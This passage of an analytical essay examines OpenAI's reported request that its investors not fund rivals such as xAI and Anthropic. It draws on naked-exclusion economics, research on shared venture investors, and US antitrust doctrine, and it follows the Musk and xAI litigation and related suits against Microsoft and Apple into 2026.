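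However, the seller in Aghion and Bolton's model collects the penalty, so it has a reason to set it high. OpenAI receives no payment when it cuts off an investor's access to information. The policy also exempts passive stakes, so it would mostly affect funds that want a close relationship with both companies.

Penalties also exclude less when the seller and the customer can renegotiate them. If an entrant with a cost of 40 appears, they could agree to lower the penalty from 50 to 30. The entrant could then charge 45, the customer would still pay 75 in total, and the seller would collect 30 instead of earning 25 on its own sale. All three would be at least as well off as before. *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract* (Spier and Whinston, 1995) found that renegotiation by itself removes Aghion and Bolton's result, but that the result returns once the model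 also includes investment. Sound Ventures' experience resembles a renegotiation, since OpenAI and Anthropic each gave it permission to hold stakes in both companies.

Whether penalties keep rivals out also depends on the number of potential entrants and buyers. *Efficient Exclusion* (2010) extended the model to many potential entrants, each of which has to spend money to enter. A high penalty then discourages entry, which leaves fewer entrants to collect it from and makes it less attractive to the parties writing the contract. *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry in Markets with Nonpivotal Buyers* (Bedre-Defolie and Biglaiser, 2017) models a market with many buyers, none of whom can decide alone whether a newcomer succeeds. In that model, an incumbent profitably uses break-up fees to keep out a newcomer, however much more efficient the newcomer is. If each investor is small compared with the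 sum a developer needs, investors are in much the same position as those buyers.

### What exclusion needs in order to work

Naked exclusion works only if the rival needs a large minimum amount of money and the incumbent can make deals with enough of the possible funders. The incumbent also benefits if investors cannot coordinate, and it depends on this if it must offer them all the same terms or can't afford to compensate them fully for promising exclusivity.

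Frontier AI fits the first requirement well. A developer that raises only a tenth of the cost of a frontier model can train a smaller model, but then it may not be competing at the frontier. Frontier AI would fit less well if developers found much cheaper ways to train, because a rival could then manage with fewer investors.

The supply of other funders is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose two sovereign funds join the ten investors in the example, and each can supply all the money the rival needs. The incumbent then has to win over both funds, as well as five of the original ten investors. A fund that supplied all six shares of the money would gain 18, so compensating both could cost 36. Even if the funds would have split the investment and gained 9 each, the incumbent would have to pay 9 to the first and then 18 to the second, because the rival could no longer be funded without it.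 The total of 27 is still more than the 20 that exclusion is worth. Approaching the funds in sequence does not help, because each knows that its refusal alone would let the rival raise the money.

Because these funds are present, the smaller investors also no longer expect the rival to fail. A promise not to back it therefore costs each of them the full 3, so they will not sign for a token payment.

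If the rival can list on the stock market, exclusion fails more simply, because the incumbent cannot get exclusivity promises from everyone who might buy the shares. But a private company has to become ready to list first, so exclusivity could still hurt a young developer with few customers and no revenue to show the public.

Investors are also better at coordinating than the customers in the original model. Venture funds often invest together, talk to one another and follow a lead investor. A lead investor that commits to a rival's round and brings others with it solves the coordination problem.

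DeGraba (2008), in *Naked Exclusion by an Input Supplier*, noted that the earlier models work only if something prevents the entrant from making exclusive offers of its own. A rival developer looking for money can offer cheaper shares, a board seat or exclusivity in the other direction. In the ten-investor example, if the incumbent has bought exactly five promises at 3 each, the rival needs to win back only one of those investors, and it can do so by offering slightly better terms before the promise becomes binding. The incumbent would then have to pay more or sign up spare investors, and it can spend only 5 more before exclusion becomes unprofitable.

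Rasmusen and colleagues, who developed the theory, were cautious about applying it. In their 2000 reply, they wrote that the three Supreme Court cases most relevant to exclusive dealing did not fit their assumptions and that the theory had not yet been tested empirically in other ways. They did not think it justified a general ban on exclusive contracts.

### How xAI and the FTC applied the argument to AI

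Musk and xAI made a version of this argument in court. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), a website that follows AI lawsuits, reproduced the paragraph on the October 2024 round from their complaint. In it, they quote a Financial Times article that described OpenAI's request as an attempt to "shut out challengers to its early lead". They also allege that the round was "heavily oversubscribed", which, if true, would have let OpenAI offer scarce places in the round in exchange for exclusivity.

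*Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024) called the request a "Fund No Competitors" edict and argued that a generative AI company needs billions of dollars, which traditional lenders do not provide. It also alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft together controlled nearly 70% of the market for generative AI products.

xAI described the investors' motives differently, however. It argued that refusing to fund rivals made sense for an investor only if all the others refused too, since any who remained free to diversify would have an advantage. From this xAI inferred that the investors had an understanding with one another. Naked exclusion needs no such understanding. In that model investors lose from exclusion, and they go along with it because they cannot organise a refusal. If they could reach an agreement, they would probably agree to fund the rival. The economic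 theory therefore lends some support to xAI's claim of harm but much less to its claim that investors conspired, which mattered a great deal for its legal case.

The motion also relied on a "powerful first-mover advantage". The idea is that an early leader gains users and revenue that help it build the next product, and that each new user may make the product more attractive to others. If so, exclusivity could do lasting damage even if it delayed a rival's funding only briefly. A rival that raised its money a year late would be further behind and need more money to catch up, which would make it easier to exclude in the next round too.

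The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that xAI's only evidence on this point, a statement by Microsoft's chief executive that OpenAI had enjoyed a "two-year lead", could not support such broad claims about the industry. A two-year lead does not show that others could not catch up. Anthropic was founded six years after OpenAI and still became one of the leading developers.

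The FTC was concerned about similar effects from cloud companies' partnerships with AI developers. When it published its study of these partnerships in January 2025, its chair, Lina Khan, warned that such deals could "create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". As with money, if a few developers tie up most of the available chips, a newcomer may not find enough to train a competitive model. In an internal document quoted by the FTC, an employee of one cloud company complained that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips, and that steep discounts were encouraging them to hoard. One company also believed that only a few developers could move beyond the best models of the time. But the FTC's staff acknowledged that their study was too narrow for a full economic analysis, and presented the loss of access as a possibility to watch.

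That same month the agency addressed investor exclusivity more directly in the xAI case. The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) told the court that if competitors had organised a boycott, the victim's ability to find resources elsewhere would be no defence. Boycott law thus applies a different test from the economic models, in which other funding can defeat exclusion entirely. The filing took no position on whether OpenAI had done what xAI alleged. It had support from both parties at the FTC. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, joined by his fellow Republican Melissa Holyoak, objected to a separate argument about unfair competition but agreed that the remaining issues were important enough to raise with the court.

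## The case that exclusivity protects confidential information

A developer may want exclusivity to protect confidential information rather than to deprive a rival of money. Investors learn a lot about the companies they fund, and an investor with stakes in two rivals can use what it learns from one to help the other. Altman gave this kind of reason for OpenAI's policy in his sworn statement. If he is right, exclusivity may reduce rivals' funding but also let a developer and its investors work together more openly.

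### How a shared investor can do harm

An investor on a developer's board learns when the next model is due, what the training will cost, how long the cash will last and which large customers are close to signing. It may also learn which research ideas failed, which could save a competitor months of expensive experiments. This information can reach a competitor without anyone sharing a document. A fund partner who has watched one company abandon a method may advise another not to try it, perhaps without noticing where the advice came from.

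An investor can also favour one company without leaking anything. Leccese (2025), in *Strategic Investment in Competitors*, models a fund that earns less from each of two companies if both succeed. Suppose the companies have a 40% and a 60% chance of success, and the fund earns 100 if only one succeeds but nothing if both do, because they compete away each other's profits. The fund's expected return is 52:

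(0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) × 100 = 52

Suppose the fund's help raises a company's chance of success by 10 percentage points. Helping only the stronger company increases the expected return to 54, while helping both reduces it to 50. If the weaker company closed, the expected return would be 60 even without the fund's help. If competition were milder, so that each company was still worth 50 to the fund when both succeeded, helping both would give the highest expected return.

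Start-ups can't easily prevent any of this by contract. Venture capitalists dislike signing non-disclosure agreements, and founders who insist on them look amateurish, according to research cited in *Exposed* (Pahnke, McDonald and colleagues, 2015). *Exposed* also quotes an entrepreneur whose investors had backed a competitor: "I never knew whose interest my board members were looking out for." A founder in that position is likely to share less and so get worse advice.

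Exclusivity is easier to check than a promise of secrecy. A company can often find out whether a fund has bought shares in a rival, but rarely whether one of the fund's partners has shared confidential information in a private conversation.

### The venture norm and its decline

Techzine noted that venture firms traditionally avoided backing direct competitors, partly to prevent leaks. In 2009, Mohr Davidow, an investor in the genetic testing company 23andMe, also backed 23andMe's direct competitor Navigenics. One observer called losing a main investor to a competitor "not a good sign".

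The norm could be expensive to follow. In February 2020 the payments company Finix announced a $35 million round led by Sequoia Capital, which had earlier invested in Stripe, a much larger payments company. Sequoia soon told Finix that it had a conflict of interest. According to Finix, Sequoia gave back its shares, board seat and information rights, and let Finix keep the money. The Irish Times' *Sequoia walks away from $21m investment due to conflict with Stripe* put the investment at $21 million and called the move highly unusual. Axios' *Behind Sequoia's stumble* (2020) treated the original investment as a beginner's mistake.

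Pat Grady, the Sequoia partner who had led the deal, said the firm had not considered Finix a direct competitor of any company it backed, but that "a variety of small data points" had since changed its view. He said Sequoia wanted to honour its commitments to the companies in its portfolio. The episode shows how much a leading firm would give up to keep their trust. It is weaker evidence that the norm deprives rivals of funding, since Finix used some of the returned shares to raise another $10 million. Sequoia also still had whatever information it had learned about Finix before it left.

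Sequoia did not apply the same rule to AI. It bought OpenAI shares when the company was worth $20 billion and later joined a $6 billion round for xAI. The Information compared this way of investing to buying an index fund. By September 2026 Sequoia had also backed Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) attributed the overlap in investors to the two companies' immense need for capital. The Philadelphia Inquirer cited a count of at least 95 investors in both companies, though the underlying data include some who bought shares from employees or earlier investors and may never have received confidential reports.

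Sound Ventures was one of the first firms to back both OpenAI and Anthropic. It dealt with the conflict by getting permission from both Altman and Amodei, after Amodei pitched Anthropic around 2023. Requiring permission lets each company judge the risk for itself, but it also lets the first company stop the investor from backing a rival, for any reason.

### What research has found about shared investors

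Pahnke and colleagues studied all 147 venture-funded American start-ups founded between 1986 and 2007 that make devices for minimally invasive surgery. For each year, they counted how many direct competitors shared an investor with each company, and how many of its products the US Food and Drug Administration approved. They adjusted for factors including the company's age, funding, patents and number of investors. Companies that shared an investor with one competitor introduced 30% fewer products a year than companies that shared with none.

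The harm depended on which company the investor seemed to favour. A company introduced 55% fewer products if the investor had funded its competitor in more rounds, but there was almost no effect if the investor had funded the company itself in more rounds. Companies that were farther from the shared investor than their competitors introduced 56% fewer products, while those that were nearer introduced 21% more. The distance result is more persuasive, because the funding result could also reflect investors' tendency to stop funding companies that are already doing badly.

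The researchers looked for leaks more directly by examining patent citations. After competitors came to share an investor, they cited each other's patents about four times as often. For companies that did not compete, citations nearly tripled, so much of the increase probably had other causes. The researchers also interviewed 30 people in and around the industry, one of whom said that product designs and regulatory information were leaking. All the venture capitalists they interviewed denied that their own firms backed competitors, though 133 of the 751 venture firms in the data did.

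The 30% figure is less reliable than it looks. It depends on a logarithmic scale, on which the first competitor counts for far more than later ones. By the same formula, a second competitor would reduce product introductions by only about another 5%. The simple count of competitors had no statistically significant effect. A smaller before-and-after comparison of matched companies also showed a reduction, but it was only weakly significant. The researchers had also expected investors with good reputations to do less damage, but found that they did more.

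Eldar and Grennan (2023), in *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about shared investors. They used legal changes in eight US states between 2000 and 2016 that let companies waive the right to sue investors and directors who took business opportunities the company might have wanted. Among about 15,000 start-ups, those incorporated in these states became 11.8 percentage points more likely to share an investor with another company in their industry. Having a shared investor was associated with 1.14 more funding rounds (the median start-up raised two), fewer failures and more stock market listings.

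These benefits appeared mainly in start-ups with a venture investor on the board and were larger when that investor also sat on other boards. The people best placed to leak secrets therefore also seem to pass on useful knowledge. But Eldar and Grennan defined an industry broadly, so many of the companies that shared an investor were not direct competitors.

Leccese's evidence helps to explain the disagreement. He used machine learning to sort 33,796 technology start-ups into about 200 narrow lines of business, and followed the lead investor from each company's first venture round. Companies that joined a fund after it had backed a competitor raised at least 48% more venture capital than similar companies with no shared investor. After the competitor joined, the first company's chance of raising money in a given year fell by about 11 percentage points, according to the estimate designed most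 carefully to separate the investor's influence from the quality of the companies it picks. The average chance across the sample was 25%. The fall roughly cancelled the advantage the first company had while it was the only one of the two with that investor.

Leccese cautions that these are not definitive causal estimates. He also could not observe whether investors leaked information or gave the first company less time and money. The first company became less likely to receive further funding from the same investor, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. When a fund backed both competitors in the same year, both benefited.

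For funds that backed OpenAI before its competitors, OpenAI is the first company, so a shared investor puts it at more risk than Anthropic or xAI. But the companies in these studies were mostly young and relied on a few investors for advice and further money, while OpenAI was worth $157 billion when it made its request and had many investors to choose from. A leak might still harm OpenAI more than it would harm a device maker, because AI developers keep many of their methods secret instead of patenting them. However, investors are probably not the main way such secrets get out. The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic knew far more about OpenAI's research than a fund could learn from board papers.

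### When a start-up should accept a strategic investor

The conflict is sharper when the investor runs a competing business. *A theory of strategic venture investing* (Hellmann, 2002) models a start-up that can raise money from such a company or from an independent venture capitalist. The best choice depends on how the start-up's success would affect the company's existing business.

A start-up should take a strategic investor's money if its product is a complement, meaning that the start-up's success helps the investor's business. Suppose the investor owns 20% of the start-up and can increase the start-up's value by 10. It gains 2 on its shares. If the start-up's growth also brings the investor's own business 3 in extra sales, the investor gains 5 in total and has good reason to help. But if that growth takes 3 away from its own business, the investor loses 1 overall and would rather not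 help. An independent investor with the same stake would still gain 2 and help.

Hellmann finds that a start-up whose product is a mild substitute for the strategic investor's should choose an independent investor. If the product is a strong substitute, the start-up should take money from both, with the independent investor leading and advising while the strategic investor stays passive. The entrepreneur earns least when the product is a mild substitute. The model also explains why strategic investors often pay more for their shares than independent ones.

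Nvidia, which sells chips to developers, is close to a pure complement. Google is both a complement and a substitute, because it sells computing to Anthropic but also competes with it through its own Gemini models. Anthropic's funding looks much like Hellmann's arrangement for strong substitutes, because financial investors led its Series G round and its strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

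A passive stake limits a strategic investor's control, but it may not protect the developer's secrets if the investor is a cloud company, which can also learn them through its business dealings with the developer. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia now have stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers have evidently accepted a large risk of leaks when they needed computing power, so it is harder to believe that a financial fund's small stake is intolerable.

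### Whether narrower protections would be enough

A developer can protect its secrets and still leave investors free to fund its rivals. The simplest way is to withhold confidential reports from anyone who also holds a stake in a competitor. The policy Altman described does this, with an exception for passive stakes. Withholding reports is easy to enforce because the developer controls what it sends. Information the investor already has remains a problem, but financial forecasts and release plans soon go out of date.

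An investor could instead set up an internal information barrier, giving each investment to separate staff who are not allowed to share files or discuss the companies with each other. This is more credible at a large asset manager than at a venture firm where a few partners decide on every investment together. Even large companies may not keep their investments separate from their cloud business. Internal documents that FTC staff read suggested that some companies linked their investments to their cloud contracts.

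Recusal, in which a director leaves the room when the board discusses a competitor, works if the two companies compete in only a small part of their business. OpenAI and Anthropic compete in nearly everything they do, so a director with duties to both would miss most of the meeting. Exclusivity therefore makes most sense for an investor who wants a board seat at both.

Information barriers and recusal do little to stop an investor from steering companies, because the investor can still give one of them less time or money. A small passive stake largely solves that problem too. An investor who put $100 million into OpenAI's October 2024 round would have owned about 0.06% of the company, which is too little to steer it, and OpenAI could easily have found another investor for its next round.

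Exclusivity is easier to defend for a young developer that depends on one lead investor. But that developer is also less likely to get it, since Leccese cites research in which the median venture-backed entrepreneur received only one offer. *How Do Social Defenses Work?*, by Hallen, Katila and Rosenberger, describes other defences for young companies, including legal, timing and social ones. Sequoia's concern for its commitments in the Finix case suggests how a social defence can work, because other founders may turn away a fund that betrays one of them.

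### Whether OpenAI's list fits the purpose

The confidentiality argument could still hold even though OpenAI's reported list includes two search companies, Perplexity and Glean. Neither company could do much with the details of how OpenAI trains its largest models, but both could benefit from knowing its prices, its customers or when it planned to launch its own search product.

Other features of the request are harder to explain. OpenAI left Cohere and Mistral off the list, though both were developing language models and had also raised money from venture investors. OpenAI may have thought they were too far behind to make good use of its secrets, but they had more use for its technical results than Glean did. The request reportedly did not cover investments that OpenAI's earlier backers had already made in the listed companies. Those backers were the best placed to leak information, although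 OpenAI could hardly have made them sell their stakes.

The confidentiality argument supports the policy Altman described much better than the request Reuters reported, mainly because the request, as reported, made no exception for investors who received no confidential information or wanted only a passive stake in a rival. Asking those investors not to invest in Anthropic or xAI protects little confidential information, if any, but could still reduce those companies' funding.

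## How antitrust law judges these arrangements

US courts would probably accept confidentiality as a good reason for some kinds of exclusivity. But they would usually consider that reason only after a rival had shown that the arrangement harmed competition, which is hard to do. A developer suing over OpenAI's October 2024 request would have to prove that investors agreed to it, identify the affected market, and show that the agreement closed off a large share of that market for long enough to matter.

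### The laws that apply

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court reads this as banning only unreasonable restraints, because a literal reading would outlaw almost any contract. A supplier that promises its steel to one customer, for example, can't sell the same steel to another.

Courts treat a few practices, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal *per se*, without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the actual harm to competition against the benefits. The Supreme Court set out the steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a way that hurts consumers. The defendant must then explain how the agreement helps competition. If the court accepts the explanation,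 the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful arrangement would have brought the same benefit.

Courts apply the rule of reason to exclusive dealing, in which an agreement stops one party from dealing with the other party's competitors. Section 3 of the Clayton Act of 1914 also covers exclusive dealing, but only in "goods, wares, merchandise, machinery, supplies, or other commodities", which courts have generally taken to mean physical goods. It forbids selling them on condition that the buyer does not deal in a competitor's products, if the effect "may be" to lessen competition substantially. OpenAI's request was similar, because it was selling shares and reportedly asked the buyers not to buy its competitors' shares. But company shares and investors' money do not fit the definition of physical goods well, so xAI sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The choice probably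 makes little practical difference, because courts measure foreclosure in much the same way under both laws.

Section 1 also requires an agreement, and a request becomes one only when somebody accepts it. In their January 2025 filing in the xAI case, the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission told the court that a tacit agreement, neither written nor spoken, can be enough, and that a court may infer joint action when one company proposes a boycott and others behave as if they had accepted. Suppose a fund received OpenAI's list, bought OpenAI shares and then turned xAI down. There was an agreement if the fund did so to keep its word to OpenAI, but not if it thought xAI's shares were too expensive. Its behavior would look the same from outside in either case, so a plaintiff needs the fund's emails or testimony.

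### How courts measure foreclosure

The leading case on exclusive dealing is Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal (1961). A Florida power company had agreed to buy all the coal for a new power station from one supplier for 20 years. The supplier wanted to escape the contract and argued that it was illegal. The lower courts agreed, because the contract covered more coal each year than peninsular Florida had previously used. The Supreme Court reversed them, holding that the relevant market was the area in which sellers competed and to which the buyer could practicably turn for supplies. About 700 producers in the Appalachian coalfields could have supplied the power station, and the contract accounted for less than 1% of their trade. The Court therefore upheld the contract despite its length.

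Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde (1984) involved a hospital near New Orleans that used only one firm of anaesthetists. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement on other grounds, but Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by three colleagues, analysed it in a separate opinion as exclusive dealing. In her view, such a deal is unreasonable only if it shuts a significant fraction of buyers or sellers out of the market, and an anaesthetist this hospital turned away could work at many others. About 30% of the parish's patients used the hospital, and lower courts have often cited the case for the idea that foreclosing 30% or less of a market is rarely enough to make an exclusive deal unlawful.

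A larger share can also be lawful if rivals have other routes to customers and the contracts are easy to leave. In Omega Environmental v. Gilbarco (1997), a maker of petrol pumps refused to supply distributors that also sold a competitor's pumps, a policy that affected 38% of the market. A jury found against the company, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, overturned the verdict because competitors could sell directly to petrol stations or recruit new distributors. The contracts also lasted only a year, and either side could end one on 60 days' notice, so a competitor with a better offer could quickly win over a distributor. Ninth Circuit decisions bind the judge in xAI's case.

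United States v. Microsoft (2001) helps plaintiffs more. The federal appeals court in Washington said that a Section 1 claim usually requires foreclosure of roughly 40% or 50% of the market, but held that a monopolist's exclusive deals can break the law even if they foreclose less. Microsoft, which dominated the market for operating systems, made deals with 14 of the 15 largest internet access providers in North America to promote its browser. Netscape, the main rival, could still reach people through downloads and the post, but the court found that the deals violated Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which bans monopolisation, because they kept use of Netscape's browser below the level needed to threaten Windows. The naked exclusion models use the same idea of a minimum scale.

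To use that stricter standard against OpenAI, a plaintiff would have to prove that OpenAI had monopoly power. The Ninth Circuit has said that courts generally look for a market share of about 65%. xAI alleged a share of nearly 70%, but that figure combines OpenAI's and Microsoft's shares, so it would help a plaintiff only if a court treated the two companies as one.

### Applying the tests to the October 2024 request

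For an investor's promise, the foreclosed share is the part of the available money that the promises tie up:

foreclosed share = money held by investors who promised ÷ all the money a rival could raise

Nobody has published how much the investors in OpenAI's round had left to invest, so the figures here are invented to show how the calculation works. In this example, venture funds have $50 billion available for frontier AI, sovereign funds have another $50 billion, and technology companies have $100 billion. If every investor who received OpenAI's request complied, it would tie up an assumed $20 billion of the venture money. The narrower policy that Altman described under oath would affect fewer investors, who are assumed to hold $5 billion.

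| Market | Money available | Share foreclosed by the reported request | Share foreclosed by the policy Altman described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture funds only | $50 billion | 40% | 10% |
| Venture and sovereign funds | $100 billion | 20% | 5% |
| Venture funds, sovereign funds and technology companies | $200 billion | 10% | 2.5% |

If the market includes only venture funds, the request covers a large enough share of it to reach the level at which courts start to worry. If the market also includes sovereign funds, that share falls well below 30%. The policy's share is far below the level of concern even in the narrowest market.

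By the reasoning in Tampa Electric, the right market includes every funder a developer could practicably turn to. For an established developer, this seems to include technology companies. By January 2025, Amazon had committed up to $8 billion to Anthropic, more than OpenAI raised in its October round. A plaintiff could reply that this money is a poor substitute, because a cloud company may want large spending commitments and early access to models in return. A new laboratory has a better argument for the narrow market than xAI or Anthropic, because it may depend on venture firms for its first money. It has no product to show a sovereign fund, and a cloud company may not yet want it as a customer.

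The result also depends on who made the promise. If one technology company with $50 billion joined the venture funds in promising not to back rivals, the foreclosed share of the widest market would rise from 10% to 35%. Microsoft took part in the October 2024 round. A court would need to read its earlier contract with OpenAI to know whether any limit on pursuing AGI with others stopped it from funding a competitor.

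Duration and ease of exit favour OpenAI. According to The Information's source, an investor could back a competitor later without penalty, which makes OpenAI's request easier to get out of than Gilbarco's contracts, which took 60 days' notice to end. An investor might feel less free if it feared losing its place in OpenAI's next round. A plaintiff could also argue that a short delay does more damage in AI than in the petrol pump market, but it would need evidence, and xAI had very little.

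Showing that a large share of funding was foreclosed would still not be enough for xAI to win under the rule of reason, because antitrust law protects competition rather than individual competitors. xAI would have to show that its shortage of money left customers with higher prices, worse models or less choice. If Google, Anthropic and Meta kept competing with OpenAI as hard as before, a court might find no harm to competition even though xAI had lost funding. Someone who cares about the number of frontier developers for safety reasons might judge that outcome differently.

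If a plaintiff did prove harm, OpenAI would then argue that it needed the arrangement to protect confidential information. The plaintiff's best reply would be to cite Altman's own account. If withdrawing an investor's information rights protects OpenAI's secrets, OpenAI had a less harmful way to protect them than asking investors not to fund its competitors.

### The boycott theories

A plaintiff can avoid most of this by proving a group boycott, an agreement among competitors to deny a rival a trading relationship it needs. Courts can treat such an agreement as illegal per se, in which case the foreclosed share does not matter. xAI relied mainly on this argument, which it made in two versions.

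In a classic group boycott, the companies that start it compete with the victim. xAI claimed that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to keep investors away from their rivals. In a "hub-and-spoke" boycott, one powerful company (the hub) pressures companies at another level of the supply chain (the spokes). OpenAI would be the hub and its investors the spokes. Under Ninth Circuit law, the per se rule applies to a hub-and-spoke boycott only if the spokes have also agreed with one another.

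Toys "R" Us v. FTC (2000), one of the cases the agencies cited, is an example. The toy retailer wanted manufacturers to stop selling popular toys to discount warehouse clubs. The manufacturers did not want to lose those sales to one another, and the FTC found that they had agreed to restrict them on the understanding that their competitors would do the same. The equivalent here would be a fund telling OpenAI that it would not invest in xAI as long as the other funds didn't either. If each fund decided separately, there would be ten agreements with OpenAI but no agreement among the funds, and a court would apply the rule of reason.

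The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission did not say which description fitted OpenAI's request. They told the judge that a boycott organised by a company at a different level of the market can still be illegal per se if competitors agreed with each other as part of the scheme. They also cited a 1959 Supreme Court decision, Klor's v. Broadway-Hale, for the rule that a boycott is not excused because its victim is too small to matter to the economy. That rule could help a new AI laboratory more than it would help xAI.

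### The ruling of March 2025

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on these theories on 4 March 2025. Musk and xAI had asked her for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant before trial. Courts rarely grant one. The plaintiff normally has to show that it will probably win, that it will suffer harm that money cannot repair without the order, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour an order.

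The judge first removed Musk from the claim about investors because he had shown no injury of his own, leaving only xAI. On the classic boycott, she found no evidence of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft's large investment in OpenAI did not prove one, and the press articles mentioned Microsoft only in passing. She also found no direct evidence of an agreement among the investors. xAI had also argued that it could win under the rule of reason by showing that a dominant company had cut it off from something it needed without a plausible justification. The judge wrote that the plaintiffs had "woefully failed" to provide evidence for this.

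She gave the press articles little weight because they were "classic hearsay", although a judge may consider hearsay at this early stage. She disregarded the declarations that xAI added later, partly because they arrived too late for OpenAI to respond. She reasoned that if the condition was common knowledge among investors, xAI could have submitted that evidence with its original motion.

xAI offered no declaration from any investor. This was a serious gap in its case, but it doesn't show that no investor felt bound. A fund that holds OpenAI shares and hopes to buy more has good reason not to testify against the company voluntarily. Before a full trial, xAI could demand documents from investors and question them under oath, which would test its claim much better.

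OpenAI offered a business justification similar to the one in Altman's declaration. It argued that experienced venture firms are more useful to a young company when they can see its sensitive information, and that a firm closely involved with a competitor could misuse that information. The judge held that xAI had failed to rebut this justification. She did not decide whether it was OpenAI's real reason, and she called the eventual outcome of the case "debatable".

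xAI also failed to show irreparable harm. Its evidence was one declaration about one investor who had decided not to invest. Meanwhile it did not deny having raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors. The judge concluded that even if OpenAI had made the demand xAI described, the evidence did not show the kind of harm that would justify an injunction. This is compatible with the agencies' advice that other sources of money are no defence to a boycott. The $11 billion counted against an emergency order, and it would probably reduce any damages, but it would not make a proven boycott legal.

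The other antitrust request concerned shared directors. Section 8 of the Clayton Act forbids one person from serving as a director of two competing companies, with exceptions for small companies and small amounts of competing sales. Reid Hoffman, already a Microsoft director, joined OpenAI's board in 2018 and left OpenAI's board in March 2023. Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft employee, was a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024. The agencies had argued that an observer can sometimes count as a director. They had also warned that a resignation may not end the case, since a company may keep the sensitive information it obtained.

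The judge reasoned that a court can keep a case if the director resigns after the lawsuit starts, but that if the director has already left, the plaintiff must show a present or threatened injury when it files. Templeton had left four months before the plaintiffs made this claim, and the judge found no evidence that Microsoft planned to send anyone back. She dismissed the claim without addressing the point about retained information, and she did not decide whether the two companies were competitors or whether an observer counts as a director.

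She also refused two requests that did not rest on antitrust law, one about OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company and one about alleged self-dealing, but offered an early trial on the conversion. The ruling ended Musk's personal claim about investors and the claim about shared directors. xAI's own Section 1 claim survived. xAI had lost a request for emergency relief on a thin record, but the merits of the claim remained undecided.

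### The case since then

In April 2025 the judge put the antitrust claims on hold indefinitely while she prepared the dispute over OpenAI's conversion for trial (Atkins, 2025, *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*), and they stayed on hold for more than a year. Musk dropped his fraud claims just before that trial, which left two of the 26 claims in his 2024 complaint (Fortune, 2026), neither of which was an antitrust claim.

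On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the judge adopted the finding and dismissed the claims the same day. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission (Fortune, 2026). They also did not consider what OpenAI had asked of its investors, so the verdict does not establish whether that request was legal.

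Within days Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal and a possible second phase on antitrust (Swift (2026), *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). On 1 July the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims and all other matters that had no final judgment (MLex (2026), *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI*). By 10 July Musk had won an order that could lead the court to consider the antitrust claims. Swift and Wilts (2026), who reported the order in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, doubted that the claims would get far, given the judge's scepticism and Microsoft's defence at trial. More than two years after the funding round, no court has decided whether OpenAI's request broke the law.

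The government has not brought a case of its own. Prasad Krishnamurthy, a law professor at Berkeley, pointed out in Bloomberg Law's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* (2026) that the FTC had investigated AI partnerships and identified risks but had not filed a complaint over any of them. He also gave a reason the agencies might hesitate. If they had barred Microsoft from investing in OpenAI, Microsoft might have spent the money on its own models, and OpenAI would have had less.

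### The suits over Microsoft's and Apple's exclusive deals

Two other lawsuits challenge exclusivity in how a developer runs or distributes its products. In October 2025 ChatGPT subscribers brought a proposed class action, Bryant v. Microsoft, in federal court in California. They claimed that Microsoft had used its exclusive cloud deal with OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT's supply of computing power, which pushed up the price of AI services (PYMNTS's *Microsoft Hit with Antitrust Lawsuit Over AI Pricing and OpenAI Deal* (2025)). The subscribers say that Microsoft undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud (Law360's *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*), whereas xAI's case alleges that the two companies worked together to harm others.

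The subscribers bought ChatGPT from OpenAI, but the restriction concerned computing that OpenAI bought from Microsoft. This makes their claim difficult because federal antitrust law generally requires a fairly direct injury. A subscriber would have to show that the deal left OpenAI short of computing, that the shortage raised the price or lowered the quality of ChatGPT, and that the general scarcity of chips would not have caused the same problems anyway. At a hearing in April 2026, Microsoft called the injury indirect and speculative and asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to dismiss the suit or send it to arbitration (Miller (2026), *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). The judge later refused arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

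The suit against Apple has gone further. In August 2025 xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and Musk's social media company X sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas over the exclusive integration of ChatGPT into Apple's devices. They alleged that Apple had 65% of the US smartphone market and OpenAI 80% of the AI chatbot market (JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*). Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case that November, but warned that this was not a judgment on the merits (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). He had already scheduled it for a four-week trial period beginning on 19 October 2026 (MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements*, 2025).

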